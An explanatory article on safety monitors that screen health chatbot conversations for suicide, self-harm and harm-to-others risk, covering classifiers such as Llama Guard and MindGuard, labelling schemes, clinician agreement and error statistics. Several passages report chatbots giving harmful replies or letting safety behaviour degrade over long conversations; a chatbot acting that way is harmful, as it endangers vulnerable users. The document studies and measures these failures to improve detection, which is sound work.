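# Safety monitoring of health chatbot conversations: detecting risk from context

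## What a safety monitor does in a health conversation

A safety monitor is a second system that reads a health chatbot's conversation and raises a flag when something in it looks dangerous. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces replies after training on vast amounts of text. The monitor is separate from the LLM and is often a much smaller model that outputs only a judgement about risk. The response to that judgement, such as showing a crisis line or calling a clinician, depends on the product.

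### The chatbots and the two harms

Many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as health products, although they weren't designed for that. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults ask chatbots for mental-health advice. Companies also sell apps for emotional support, such as Wysa and Ash, and some clinics are developing chatbots for their own patients. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* describes CARES-MDD, a chatbot that chats in Cantonese with people in psychiatric care for depression in Hong Kong.

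On any of these, the user may be in danger. Most published work concerns suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts that range from a passive wish to be dead to an active intention to end one's life. Sometimes the signs appear only in the chat. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in the chatbot for months. Her therapist, parents and best friend did not know she was suicidal.

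The other harm is a reply that gives dangerous advice or encouragement, which can happen even when the user is not suicidal. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes someone who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. A chatbot that responds with friendly curiosity could strengthen the belief. Either harm can occur without the other, since a chatbot may answer a person in crisis well or a calm person terribly, so Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues measured the two separately in *Between Help and Harm*. They sorted 2,046 user messages by type of crisis, then had five models answer each message and rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Two models very rarely gave harmful replies, and the other three did so markedly more often. All five handled indirect signs of risk poorly.

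### From a message to an action

A turn is one message by the user or one reply by the chatbot. When the user sends a message, the monitor receives a copy, either alone or with the conversation history, meaning all the earlier turns. The monitor converts the text into a risk score. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers who use the company's free classifier, describes thirteen scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harmful content. Three of them cover self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, statements by a speaker who intends to do it, and instructions for doing it.

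The monitor then compares the score with a threshold and raises a flag if the score is higher. In the guide's worked example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which raises a flag, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which does not. Its self-harm score is about 0.001. These scores measure the model's confidence that the content belongs in a category, not the chance that anyone will come to harm.

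When the classifier is a language model, the score comes from the probabilities it already computes for words. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained a model at Meta to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", and used the probability of that first word as the score.

A flag affects the user only if the system acts on it, which is called escalation. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, such as filtering the text or sending it to a human reviewer, rather than as an automatic decision to block. On Claude.ai, Anthropic shows a banner with helplines for the user's country. Ash also shows a banner, and *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. CARES-MDD suspends the chat and shows a fixed screen of hotline numbers. The system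 in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) changes the reply itself by giving the chatbot clinical guidance for the type of risk once a further check has confirmed it.

### Whose words the monitor reads

Some monitors, including Ash's live monitor and the design by Areias and colleagues, judge only what the user writes. They can detect a person in distress, but not a chatbot that encourages the sleepless driver. Other monitors judge the chatbot's replies. OpenAI, for example, runs classifiers on ChatGPT's answers and automatically blocks those that break its safety rules.

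Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service check both users' messages and chatbots' replies. Inan and colleagues argued that these are distinct tasks, because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly provide it, and they believed their work was the first to separate them. In their example, a user asks an odd but harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot gives a harmful answer, suggesting that the user steal one from a zoo.

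A monitor that reads the chatbot's replies can flag a careful refusal simply because it mentions self-harm, as OpenAI warns. Many chatbots also show a reply word by word as the model produces it, but the moderation scores arrive only once the whole reply is complete. To stop a bad answer from reaching the user, developers have to hold the reply back until then.

### Why the monitor is separate from the chatbot

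Developers do, to some extent, train chatbots to watch for danger themselves, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

In late 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 56% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The figures for its successor, Opus 4.5, were 98.6% and 86%. The two tests used different scenarios, so length alone may not explain the gap. In a harder test, the models continued real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 91% of the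 time. Anthropic says changing course is hard in this test because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. A monitor may avoid this problem because it didn't write those replies.

Separation also allows the two systems to do different things at once. If an Ash user talks about a suicide attempt from years ago, the banner can appear while the chatbot continues the conversation instead of switching to a crisis script. One system can also respond to a risk that the other misses. In a sample of 20,000 real conversations, Stamatis and colleagues found 80 involving suicidal ideation or self-injury that Ash's live monitor had missed, and in 77 of them the chatbot had still offered crisis resources. That is reassuring about Ash, but it depends on a chatbot with clinical training. In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*,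 Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven studies, mostly of models now well out of date. In one of those studies, none of 29 commercial chatbots met the criteria for an adequate response to a suicidal crisis.

### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor can miss a person in danger or flag someone who is not. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a study of how to grade suicide risk in online posts, discusses both the harm of missing high-risk cases and the harm of false alarms, which tire out responders, erode users' trust and strain crisis services.

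The counts below show how researchers measure both errors. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind Ash, drew 600 conversations at random from their sample. Clinicians read them without access to any automatic verdict. The researchers then compared the clinicians' labels with those of an LLM judge, a language model that labels conversations in place of a human rater. They ran the judge four times on each conversation and counted a flag when at least three runs found suicidal ideation or self-injury. (They used the judge for their audit. It is not the monitor that runs live in the app, but the arithmetic is the same.)

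| | Clinicians found risk | Clinicians found no risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

Sensitivity is the share of risky cases that the monitor flags, here 6 of 6, or 100%. With so few cases this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, 5 of 594, or 0.8%. Specificity is one minus that rate, or 99.2%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are risky, 6 of 11, or 55%. The monitor was right about more than 99% of harmless conversations, but 5 of its 11 flags were still false alarms.

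The reason is the base rate, which is how common truly risky cases are among everything the monitor reads. Here it was 6 in 600, or 1%. The four quantities hang together like this:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is usually far lower on a general assistant. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm content in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI. If a monitor with the same sensitivity and false positive rate as the Ash judge screened a million such prompts, it would flag all 400 that involved self-harm and about 8,400 that did not. Its positive predictive value would drop from 55% to under 5%.

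Rates per prompt, per conversation and per user are not interchangeable. OpenAI's best-known figure is per user. According to NPR, the company found that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people.

### How a single message can mislead

Suppose a user has spent ten minutes with a chatbot polishing a wedding toast. When the chatbot proposes a joke about the groom, the user replies, "I'm going to die up there on Saturday." The draft of the toast makes it clear that the user is describing stage fright, although the sentence alone mentions the user's death and a date.

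Suppose a different user has written, over several messages, that they are a burden and that their family would manage better without them. They then ask for help writing an advert to find their cat a permanent new home. A monitor that checks only this last message would find only a routine request about a pet. A clinician who had read the whole conversation would immediately want to know why the user is giving up the cat, because giving away a pet can be a sign that someone is planning suicide.

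False alarms and missed warning signs both occur in practice. Areias and colleagues list metaphor, exaggeration and talk of past events among the usual causes of false alarms. Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots struggled in tests when warning signs were spread across several messages, which is how adolescents often disclose them.

### From keywords to whole conversations

The oldest monitors are lists of words. *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps*, a 2023 review, found that some apps could detect a crisis from a few terms such as "suicide", but otherwise relied on users to tell them. A list that includes "die" flags a harmless wedding toast containing the word and misses a message that suggests risk without using it. Lists are still in use, perhaps because clinicians can read every rule and know exactly what will trigger it. CARES-MDD, a 2026 system built on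 a modern language model, screens for terms that include "death" and "giving up".

Around 2021, researchers began to propose trained classifiers for detecting risk. Deshpande and Warren could not get confidential counselling records for *Self-Harm Detection for Mental Health Chatbots*, so they used Reddit posts. Their examples of risk came mainly from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and their harmless examples came from forums about football and video games. Models trained only on these examples wrongly flagged many posts from a domestic violence forum, which were full of distress but rarely about self-harm. After the researchers added such posts to the training data and switched to BERT, which represents each word using the words around it, the classifier labelled 92.13% of test posts correctly.

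That result is less impressive than it sounds, because Deshpande and Warren had balanced their data so that half the posts showed risk. If 1% of messages were risky, and the classifier were right 92.13% of the time on both risky and harmless messages, only about one flag in ten would be correct. They also acknowledged that its performance on real chatbot messages was unknown.

General-purpose guardrail classifiers followed in December 2023 with Llama Guard. These models sort messages or replies into safe and unsafe while a chat is running. Self-harm was one of Llama Guard's six categories of harm, but only 89 of the 13,997 prompts in its dataset fell into it. Inan and colleagues kept only the opening message of each conversation they drew on. Llama Guard could accept a long conversation as input, but it was trained on single exchanges.

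Attention moved to whole conversations in 2025 and 2026, after several deaths and OpenAI's statement about long chats. Sword Health, a digital health company, released MindGuard, which judges each user message together with the conversation history (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, *MindGuard*, 2026). In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation to the next (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*). Evidence from live use has come more slowly. As late as August 2026, Zuromski and colleagues called research on real-time detection inside consumer chatbots "virtually nonexistent", though their review left out purpose-built apps such as Ash.

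## Deciding what counts as risk

A monitor trained on labelled conversations learns to reproduce the labels. If the people who label the training data mark every mention of a past suicide attempt as risky, the monitor will flag a user who says they recovered from one ten years ago. If they mark only current danger, it will learn not to flag that message. Researchers usually test the monitor against labels from the same scheme, so the test results may never reveal a bad definition of risk.

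### Three ways to divide up risk

MindGuard uses the simplest scheme. Farinhas and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to sort user messages into safe, self-harm and harm to others. Self-harm includes suicidal ideation, direct or hinted at. Harm to others includes threats against particular people and the abuse or neglect of a child or other dependent. They separated the two kinds of harm because a therapist must respond to them differently. With a suicidal patient, the therapist assesses the risk and they draw up a safety plan together. A credible threat to someone else, or a sign of child abuse, can create a professional duty to protect the possible victim or report the case.

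Messages about distress, such as depression, anxiety or past trauma, count as safe if nothing in them points to current danger. Figures of speech like "I'm drowning in work" also count as safe. Farinhas and colleagues argue that treating all such messages as unsafe would disrupt the support people came for and make them less willing to open up.

*CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) uses finer categories. Clinicians labelled 1,020 Reddit posts for seven types of crisis: passive suicidal ideation, active suicidal ideation, self-harm without suicidal intent, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse. The types reflect what clinicians must manage or report. The clinicians also marked each crisis as ongoing or past, because an ongoing crisis may need an immediate response, while a past one is mainly background for judging risk. The distinction between passive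 and active suicidal ideation follows the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical tool. A wish to be dead without a plan is passive, and any mention of a method, intent or preparation makes it active.

A scheme with more categories can still miss risks that a smaller one covers. CRADLE Bench labels only what the poster has experienced, so it has no label for a user who threatens to hurt somebody else. MindGuard has one, but an adult whose partner beats them fits none of its three categories well. A company that adopted either scheme unchanged would get a monitor with a gap, and tests built on the same scheme would not reveal it.

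The details of a definition also affect what counts as an error. CRADLE Bench counts behaviour as child abuse only if the perpetrator is an adult. The clinicians therefore labelled one post about an older child's behaviour as sexual harassment, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both added child abuse. Only 54% of GPT-5's labels for ongoing child abuse matched the clinicians' labels. Some of the mismatches are probably cases that a school counsellor would want to know about.

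Neither scheme grades the overall severity of a case, although the split between active and passive ideation partly does so. *MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of severe, moderate, minor and no risk, with extra labels for "unsure" and "not related". A separate label records the type of concern, such as an attempt, suicidal behaviour or ideation. These labels are meant for triage, which is deciding whom to help first when there are more flags than people to read them. Severe cases need immediate intervention.

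The weakness of MHDash is how it labels conversations. Psychology experts labelled single social media posts, which GPT-4o then turned into 1,000 conversations of ten rounds each. Every conversation kept the labels of its post, even though GPT-4o also had to follow one of eight conversational patterns, including recovery and crisis escalation. A conversation based on a "moderate" post could therefore calm down or get steadily worse and still be labelled "moderate". The experts were often unsure about the risk even in the posts, and 98 conversations have the risk level "unsure", compared with 45 that have "severe". Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with each other.

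### Alert and Confirm

A monitor cannot learn when to act from a single label for a whole post or conversation. *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) captures the timing with CRADLE-Dialogue, a set of 600 conversations that GPT-5 wrote from CRADLE Bench posts. Clinicians labeled the conversations turn by turn, using two kinds of label. An Alert marks the first ambiguous sign of a possible crisis that would worry a trained clinician. A Confirm marks the first turn where the type of crisis becomes explicit.

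If a user writes that they "relapsed" yesterday, they could mean drinking, self-harm or something else, so the turn gets an Alert. If the listener asks what they mean and the user says they hurt themselves again, that reply gets a Confirm for ongoing self-harm. An Alert records whether the crisis seems ongoing or past but not its type, because early signs are often so vague that clinicians would disagree on the type. Ordinary exhaustion or frustration does not get an Alert.

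Each crisis gets at most one Alert and one Confirm. In one of the worked examples that Byun and colleagues wrote for the models, a user who has already disclosed an abusive partner says that the partner hit them again last night. The correct label for this message is "none", because the crisis is already on record. The label means only that nothing new has come up, and treating it as "safe" in a product would be a serious mistake.

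The point of an Alert is to let a system respond before the danger is explicit. It is not always possible. Of the 417 conversations with a Confirm, only 203 also had an Alert, so in the other 214 the clinicians saw no ambiguous sign that deserved its own label. (The proportion in real conversations may differ, as the researchers told GPT-5 roughly when to reveal each crisis.)

### How far clinicians agree

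For MindGuard's test set, ten psychologists played patients in chats with a therapy model, and three other psychologists labelled each of the 1,134 user turns. The labellers saw the earlier conversation but not the chatbot's next reply. All three gave the same label to 94.4% of turns, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.57.

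Both figures are right. They differ so much because only 3.7% of the turns were unsafe. In the invented example below, two clinicians label 100 turns, and each marks four as risky.

| | Clinician B: risky | Clinician B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: risky | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Clinician A: safe | 2 | 94 | 96 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

They agree on 96 turns out of 100. But two people who each picked four turns at random would be expected to agree on about 92, simply because nearly everything is safe:

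chance agreement = (0.04 × 0.04) + (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.923

Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure for two raters, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieved:

kappa = (0.96 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923) = 0.48

If half the turns had been risky, with the same four disagreements, raw agreement would still be 96%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.92. Kappa is low in the example because the clinicians agreed on only two of the six turns that either of them marked as risky.

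MindGuard also had more disputed turns than unsafe ones. The psychologists disagreed on 5.6% of turns, or about 64, while only about 42 turns ended up with an unsafe label.

In CRADLE-Dialogue, pairs of clinicians gave identical labels to 91.7% to 97.1% of all turns, but when Byun and colleagues counted only the turns with a crisis label, average kappa ranged from 0.51 to 0.75. Kappa for ongoing Alerts was 0.30 to 0.59, compared with 0.86 to 1.00 for a Confirm of past rape. Practice may help clinicians agree on explicit crises. Between the first and second rounds of labelling, kappa for active, ongoing suicidal ideation rose from 0.44 to 0.90 in one pair and from 0.40 to 0.75 in the other. For ongoing Alerts, it stayed almost the same in one pair (0.59 to 0.58) and rose only from 0.30 to 0.43 in the other. Each label had few cases, however, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

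Agreement between labelers also depends on what they are asked to judge. In the Sword Health study of a monitor with a second check, Areias and colleagues had five psychologists label simulated conversations. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for single turns. The psychologists mostly agreed on whether a conversation contained risk, but less on where the risk began. They usually picked the same starting turn, and when they didn't, they were about two turns apart on average.

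Some researchers think kappa and alpha understate agreement when one category dominates. They prefer Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low in such cases. In the data from Areias and colleagues, AC1 and alpha are nearly the same for whole conversations, three quarters of which contained risk (0.80 and 0.79). For individual turns, most of which were safe, AC1 is 0.88 and alpha is 0.60.

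CRADLE Bench has a more extreme case. In the third round of trial labelling, on 60 posts, mean kappa was 0.63 and mean AC1 was 0.96. For past self-harm, kappa was −0.03 and AC1 was 0.93. Those two values are possible only if one clinician used the label on one post, the other used it on three, and they never chose the same post. AC1 is high because they agreed about the 56 posts that neither of them marked. Four posts are too few for either number to be reliable, but the 0.93 is more misleading for a monitor that has to find rare cases. After this round, Byun and colleagues judged the guidelines stable and gave each of the remaining posts, which make up most of the benchmark, to a single clinician.

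### Labels for the chatbot's replies

Agreement was poorest in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which labels the chatbot's replies rather than the user's messages. It contains 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's messages and, for each conversation, finalised a checklist of what a good reply should do, such as naming a suitable crisis line.

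Three clinicians also rated 492 chatbot replies turn by turn, judging how safe each reply was on a three-point scale and whether it was fit to send. Their agreement was hardly better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (which extends kappa to several raters) of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send. The researchers withdrew the ratings, along with their attempt to measure whether replies get worse as a conversation goes on.

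These ratings concern the replies, so the low kappa does not show that clinicians are unable to recognise a user in danger. Rein and colleagues also do not report raw agreement for the ratings. If nearly all the replies were acceptable, the rare-event problem could explain part of the low kappa.

It probably does not explain all of it, since the same clinicians reached a kappa of 0.64 when they used the checklists on the final replies of the same conversations. They agreed most on items about whether some definite thing was present. For example, they agreed 89.5% of the time on items about crisis resources, but only 75.1% of the time on items about whether the reply identified the user's distress. The instructions did not specify whether a reply had to name the distress or could show understanding through its actions, and Rein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this fault in their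 instructions rather than to an unavoidable difference of clinical opinion.

Definite criteria also help by separating failures that a general safety rating would combine. Of 25 models, the best met 88.4% of the checklist items, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. When a model met every item about recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one item about resources 35.3% of the time. Most of those replies mentioned some form of human help, but it was incomplete or too generic.

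### Settling disagreements

Someone has to combine conflicting labels into a single label before a monitor can learn from them. MindGuard's test set uses the majority vote of three psychologists. Areias and colleagues counted a turn as risky if any psychologist flagged it. For CRADLE-Dialogue, the two original clinicians agreed completely on 323 conversations. A third clinician, who could not see the earlier labels, then relabelled the disputed turns in the other 277. The third set of labels produced a majority in 132 of these conversations, and a senior clinician decided the remaining 145.

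The choice changes how well the same monitor appears to perform. In another invented example, three clinicians label 1,000 turns and a monitor flags 70 of them. The monitor does best on the turns where the clinicians are most certain.

| Clinicians who mark the turn as risky | Turns | Turns the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 20 | 19 |
| Two | 15 | 12 |
| One | 40 | 16 |
| None | 925 | 23 |

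For senior adjudication, suppose a senior clinician reviews the 55 disputed turns and decides that 25 of them are risky, 17 of which the monitor had flagged. The three rules then give these results:

| Rule | Risky turns | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35 | 89% (31 of 35) | 4.0% (39 of 965) | 44% (31 of 70) |
| Senior clinician decides disputed turns | 45 | 80% (36 of 45) | 3.6% (34 of 955) | 51% (36 of 70) |
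| Any single flag counts | 75 | 63% (47 of 75) | 2.5% (23 of 925) | 67% (47 of 70) |

Under the majority rule, the monitor seems to catch nearly every risky turn but raise many false alarms. If a single flag is enough to label a turn risky, the monitor seems to miss more than a third of the risky turns, but two thirds of its alarms are correct. Comparing the sensitivity of two published monitors makes little sense unless their labels were decided in the same way.

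A majority vote protects the data from one careless rater, but it also discards the concern of a clinician who noticed something the other two missed. If one unsafe vote had been enough in MindGuard's test set, the share of unsafe turns would have risen from 3.7% to at least 5.6%, because every split turn has at least one unsafe vote.

Senior adjudication gives hard cases a second look, but the result depends on one person. In CRADLE-Dialogue, that person settled 145 conversations, almost a quarter of the total. In 59 of them, the clinicians had already agreed on the labels, at least by majority, and differed only over which turn they belonged to. In CRADLE Bench, a senior psychologist rechecked 131 of the 600 test posts because GPT and Claude had disagreed with the human label. This finds slips without rechecking every post, but it misses any mistake that the models shared with the clinician.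 It is also likely to shift the answer key towards the answers of the models that the benchmark is supposed to test.

Areias and colleagues defend counting any single flag because missing a real crisis could lead to a death. That seems reasonable if a flag leads only to a gentle question, and less so if it leads to a call to emergency services. Their psychologists were also told to "prioritize safety" in ambiguous cases, so the rule adds caution to labels that were already cautious. CRADLE Bench's clinicians were instead told to leave a post unlabelled if they were unsure.

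Counting a turn as risky if anyone flags it also makes the result depend on the number of readers. Areias and colleagues had five psychologists read the conversations of some simulated patients and three read the rest. If each psychologist mistakenly flagged 2% of harmless turns, independently of the others, three readers would mislabel 5.9% of harmless turns as risky and five would mislabel 9.6%. This may partly explain why their system's sensitivity was 0.92 by conversation but only 0.57 by turn, though a conversation is also easier to get right because one correct flag anywhere in it is enough. They did not publish the figures under a majority vote, but they have released the annotated conversations, so others may be able to calculate them.

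Researchers can keep all the votes instead of reducing them to one answer. When Areias and colleagues analysed how well the chatbots responded to risk, they kept every psychologist's rating and used a statistical model that accounted for the differences. Researchers testing a monitor could similarly report sensitivity separately for each level of agreement. In the example, sensitivity would be 95% for turns that all three clinicians marked, 80% for turns that two marked and 40% for turns that only one marked.

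## Reading a message in the light of the conversation before it

A user of a therapy chatbot writes, "She pushes me, so I push her back." Farinhas and colleagues use this message to show why a monitor needs context. On its own, the message could describe two sisters squabbling. If the user has already said that they look after their elderly mother, it may be a sign of elder abuse.

### The task

At turn t, the monitor receives the user's new message, mₜ, and the conversation history. It has to choose a category, yₜ, for the new message alone:

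(m₁, …, mₜ₋₁), mₜ → yₜ, where yₜ is safe, self-harm or harm to others

In MindGuard's version of the task, a new message's category depends on whether it adds a sign of risk that should change how the system handles the conversation. The monitor may therefore flag one message and not the next. It also has to classify each message before the user writes again, without the later messages that a reader of the finished transcript would have.

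### How MindGuard learned the task

Dangerous messages are rare in real chats, so Farinhas and colleagues trained MindGuard on simulated ones. With help from clinicians, they wrote about 300 scenarios. Each describes a patient's state of mind, how they talk and how the risk should develop, for example by rising gradually, staying ambiguous or easing off. In one scenario, a lonely person makes small talk for five messages, wonders in the next two whether anyone would notice if they disappeared, and only then says they want to die. In another, someone considers leaving a career after ten years, and nothing dangerous comes up.

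GLM-4.6, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, played the patients. Two models fine-tuned for mental-health conversations played the therapist without seeing the scenario. GLM-4.6 was also the LLM judge. It read a numbered list of all the user's messages in the finished conversation and labelled each one. The researchers took the majority verdict of five runs.

To get better labels, Farinhas and colleagues let the judge see later messages, which a live monitor cannot see. Suppose a user writes "I've got everything sorted for the weekend" and reveals a suicide plan two messages later. With hindsight, the judge may label the first message as self-harm. Trained on enough such examples, the classifier may catch early hints of danger, but it may also flag similar messages from people who have only finished their chores. Farinhas and colleagues reduce this problem by instructing the judge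 to label each message on its own content.

The result was 5,812 labelled user turns, of which 62.1% were safe, 21.3% self-harm and 16.5% harm to others. Farinhas and colleagues used them to fine-tune two versions of Qwen3Guard, an existing guardrail classifier, with 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each example, the model received the category definitions and the conversation, and gave a verdict on the last user message. Training made the correct verdict more probable and did not score the rest of the text, so the model was not learning to write like a patient or a therapist.

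A weakness of this method is that the same model, GLM-4.6, wrote the patients' lines and labelled them. If it captures only some of the ways suicidal people talk, both the messages and the labels will have that limitation. The test on conversations written and labelled by psychologists is therefore especially important.

### How the word "unsafe" becomes a score

Like Llama Guard, MindGuard takes its score from the probability of the word "unsafe" in its answer. The model first calculates a number, z, for every word it could produce next, and then converts these numbers into probabilities:

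P(unsafe) = exp(z for "unsafe") ÷ the sum of exp(z) over all possible words

(Strictly, these are tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) Farinhas and colleagues used the logarithm of this probability as the risk score. A probability of 0.02 gives a score of −3.9, and one of 0.9 gives −0.1. Taking the logarithm doesn't change how the messages rank, so a developer can work with either number.

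A message with a 20% probability of "unsafe" would normally get the verdict "safe", but a cautious developer could set the threshold at 10% and flag it.

### The test on psychologists' conversations

For the test, each psychologist played low-risk and high-risk versions of characters such as an electrician or a high school principal. Each chat lasted 25 minutes. The 67 conversations contain 1,134 user turns, of which 42 are unsafe (20 for self-harm and 22 for harm to others).

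Farinhas and colleagues compared MindGuard with both Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier, and gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons about a written safety policy before classifying the text. In the results below, B stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | AUROC | False positive rate at 90% sensitivity | False positive rate at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.740 | 71.3% | 79.9% |
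| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.795 | 82.2% | 93.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe turn has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The test set contains 42 × 1,092 = 45,864 pairs of one unsafe and one safe turn, and MindGuard 8B ranks 98.2% of them correctly.

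The other columns show how often the models wrongly flag safe turns when set to catch most of the unsafe ones. At 90% sensitivity, MindGuard 8B would wrongly flag about 34 of the 1,092 safe turns, and Llama Guard 3 8B about 72.

These figures are very uncertain because there are only 42 unsafe turns. A model reaches 90% sensitivity when it catches 38 of them and 95% when it catches 40, so only two messages separate the last two columns. A few differently worded messages could change either column a lot. For AUROC, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about 0.03 for MindGuard 8B and 0.04 for Llama Guard 3 8B, while the gap between them is 0.012. A paired comparison would be more precise because both models scored the same turns. But the unsafe turns come from just 17 conversations, and messages from one conversation tend to resemble each other, which increases the uncertainty.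 The test can show that MindGuard is much better than Llama Guard 3 1B, but not that it ranks turns better than Llama Guard 3 8B.

Farinhas and colleagues also counted how the models classified turns without adjusting any threshold. MindGuard 8B flagged 37 of the 42 unsafe turns and wrongly flagged 32 safe ones. It caught all 22 unsafe turns about harm to others but only 15 of the 20 about self-harm, a sensitivity of 75% (95% confidence interval about 51% to 91%). The self-harm figure is less impressive than the AUROC but more relevant to a company that mainly wants to detect suicidal users.

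gpt-oss-safeguard looks better when judged by its plain verdicts. The 20B version caught 26 unsafe turns and wrongly flagged only 14 safe ones, but reaching 90% sensitivity raised its false positive rate to 82.2%. Perhaps its scores are close to the extremes once it has finished reasoning, so the unsafe turns it misses score as low as harmless ones. A threshold low enough to catch the missed turns would then flag harmless turns too.

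The comparison with Llama Guard 3 may also be somewhat unfair. Its instructions for this test listed hopelessness, loss of interest and a dramatic worsening of mood as signs of self-harm risk. Under the psychologists' scheme, distress was safe unless something pointed to current danger, so some of Llama Guard's false alarms may come from following its instructions.

Comparing MindGuard with the model it was fine-tuned from gives better evidence of the training's effect. Before fine-tuning, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard in its strict setting had a false positive rate of 15.0% at 90% sensitivity, compared with 3.1% afterwards. Part of the improvement may come from the new definitions, because the original model was tested with its own categories. None of these comparisons measures the value of the conversation history, because Farinhas and colleagues did not publish results for MindGuard without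 it.

### A test of the whole system

Farinhas and colleagues also tested whether flags change what the chatbot does. They wrote 145 scripts in which a simulated patient begins with an ordinary subject, such as stress at work, and later reveals a crisis. They ran each script five times, for 725 conversations. When the monitor flagged a message, the system instructed the chatbot to respond to the danger.

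Without a monitor, the chatbot, GLM-4.6, continued ordinary therapy instead of responding to the crisis in 25.1% of conversations. Adding MindGuard 4B as the monitor reduced this to 7.6%. It also reduced the share of conversations in which the chatbot engaged harmfully with the crisis from 13.7% to 3.3%. The largest gpt-oss-safeguard model reduced the two rates by 44% and 50%, compared with 70% and 76% for MindGuard 4B.

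Every script contained a crisis, so this test could not penalise false alarms, and a monitor that flagged every message might have done very well. GLM-4.6 was also the judge, so it graded its own replies in this part of the test. Farinhas and colleagues describe the exercise as an illustration rather than a full measure of safety.

### The same model with and without context

The most direct way to measure the value of context is to run the same model on the same messages with and without the surrounding conversation. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with group chats in *SuiChat-CN*. They collected 258,228 messages from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide and built 13,312 segments around messages that contained a possible warning sign.

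In one segment, a member talks about dying, but a friend's reply shows that they have just lost a game. In another, a member's message looks harmless, but the messages around it express a lasting feeling that life is meaningless. Experts judged the first member to be at low risk and the second at high risk, the reverse of what the two messages suggest on their own.

Wang and colleagues had models sort the segments into six categories, showing them either the full segment or only the suspicious message. They report F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, on a scale of 0 to 100. Of the 21 models in their main comparison, 18 did worse without context, and the median loss across all 21 was 3 points. GPT-5, for example, fell from 72.0 to 69.2. Three models improved, although Wang and colleagues write that removing context always worsens performance.

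Context became more consistently useful after fine-tuning. The results for four of the seven models they trained are below.

| Model | Before training: message only | Before training: with context | After training: message only | After training: with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.9 | 62.5 | 74.9 | 84.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 24.9 | 32.5 | 73.5 | 79.2 |
| GLM4-Z1-9B | 63.2 | 65.8 | 80.6 | 86.9 |
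| Phi-4 | 59.1 | 61.6 | 78.9 | 81.7 |

Adding the surrounding messages lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 5.4 points before training and raised it by 9.3 points afterwards. After training, all seven models did better with context, by 2.8 to 9.3 points. This makes sense, since a model has to learn which parts of a long conversation matter. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, a 2025 paper, reports a similar problem. Its toxicity classifier, trained mainly on short texts, did substantially better on single messages than on whole conversations.

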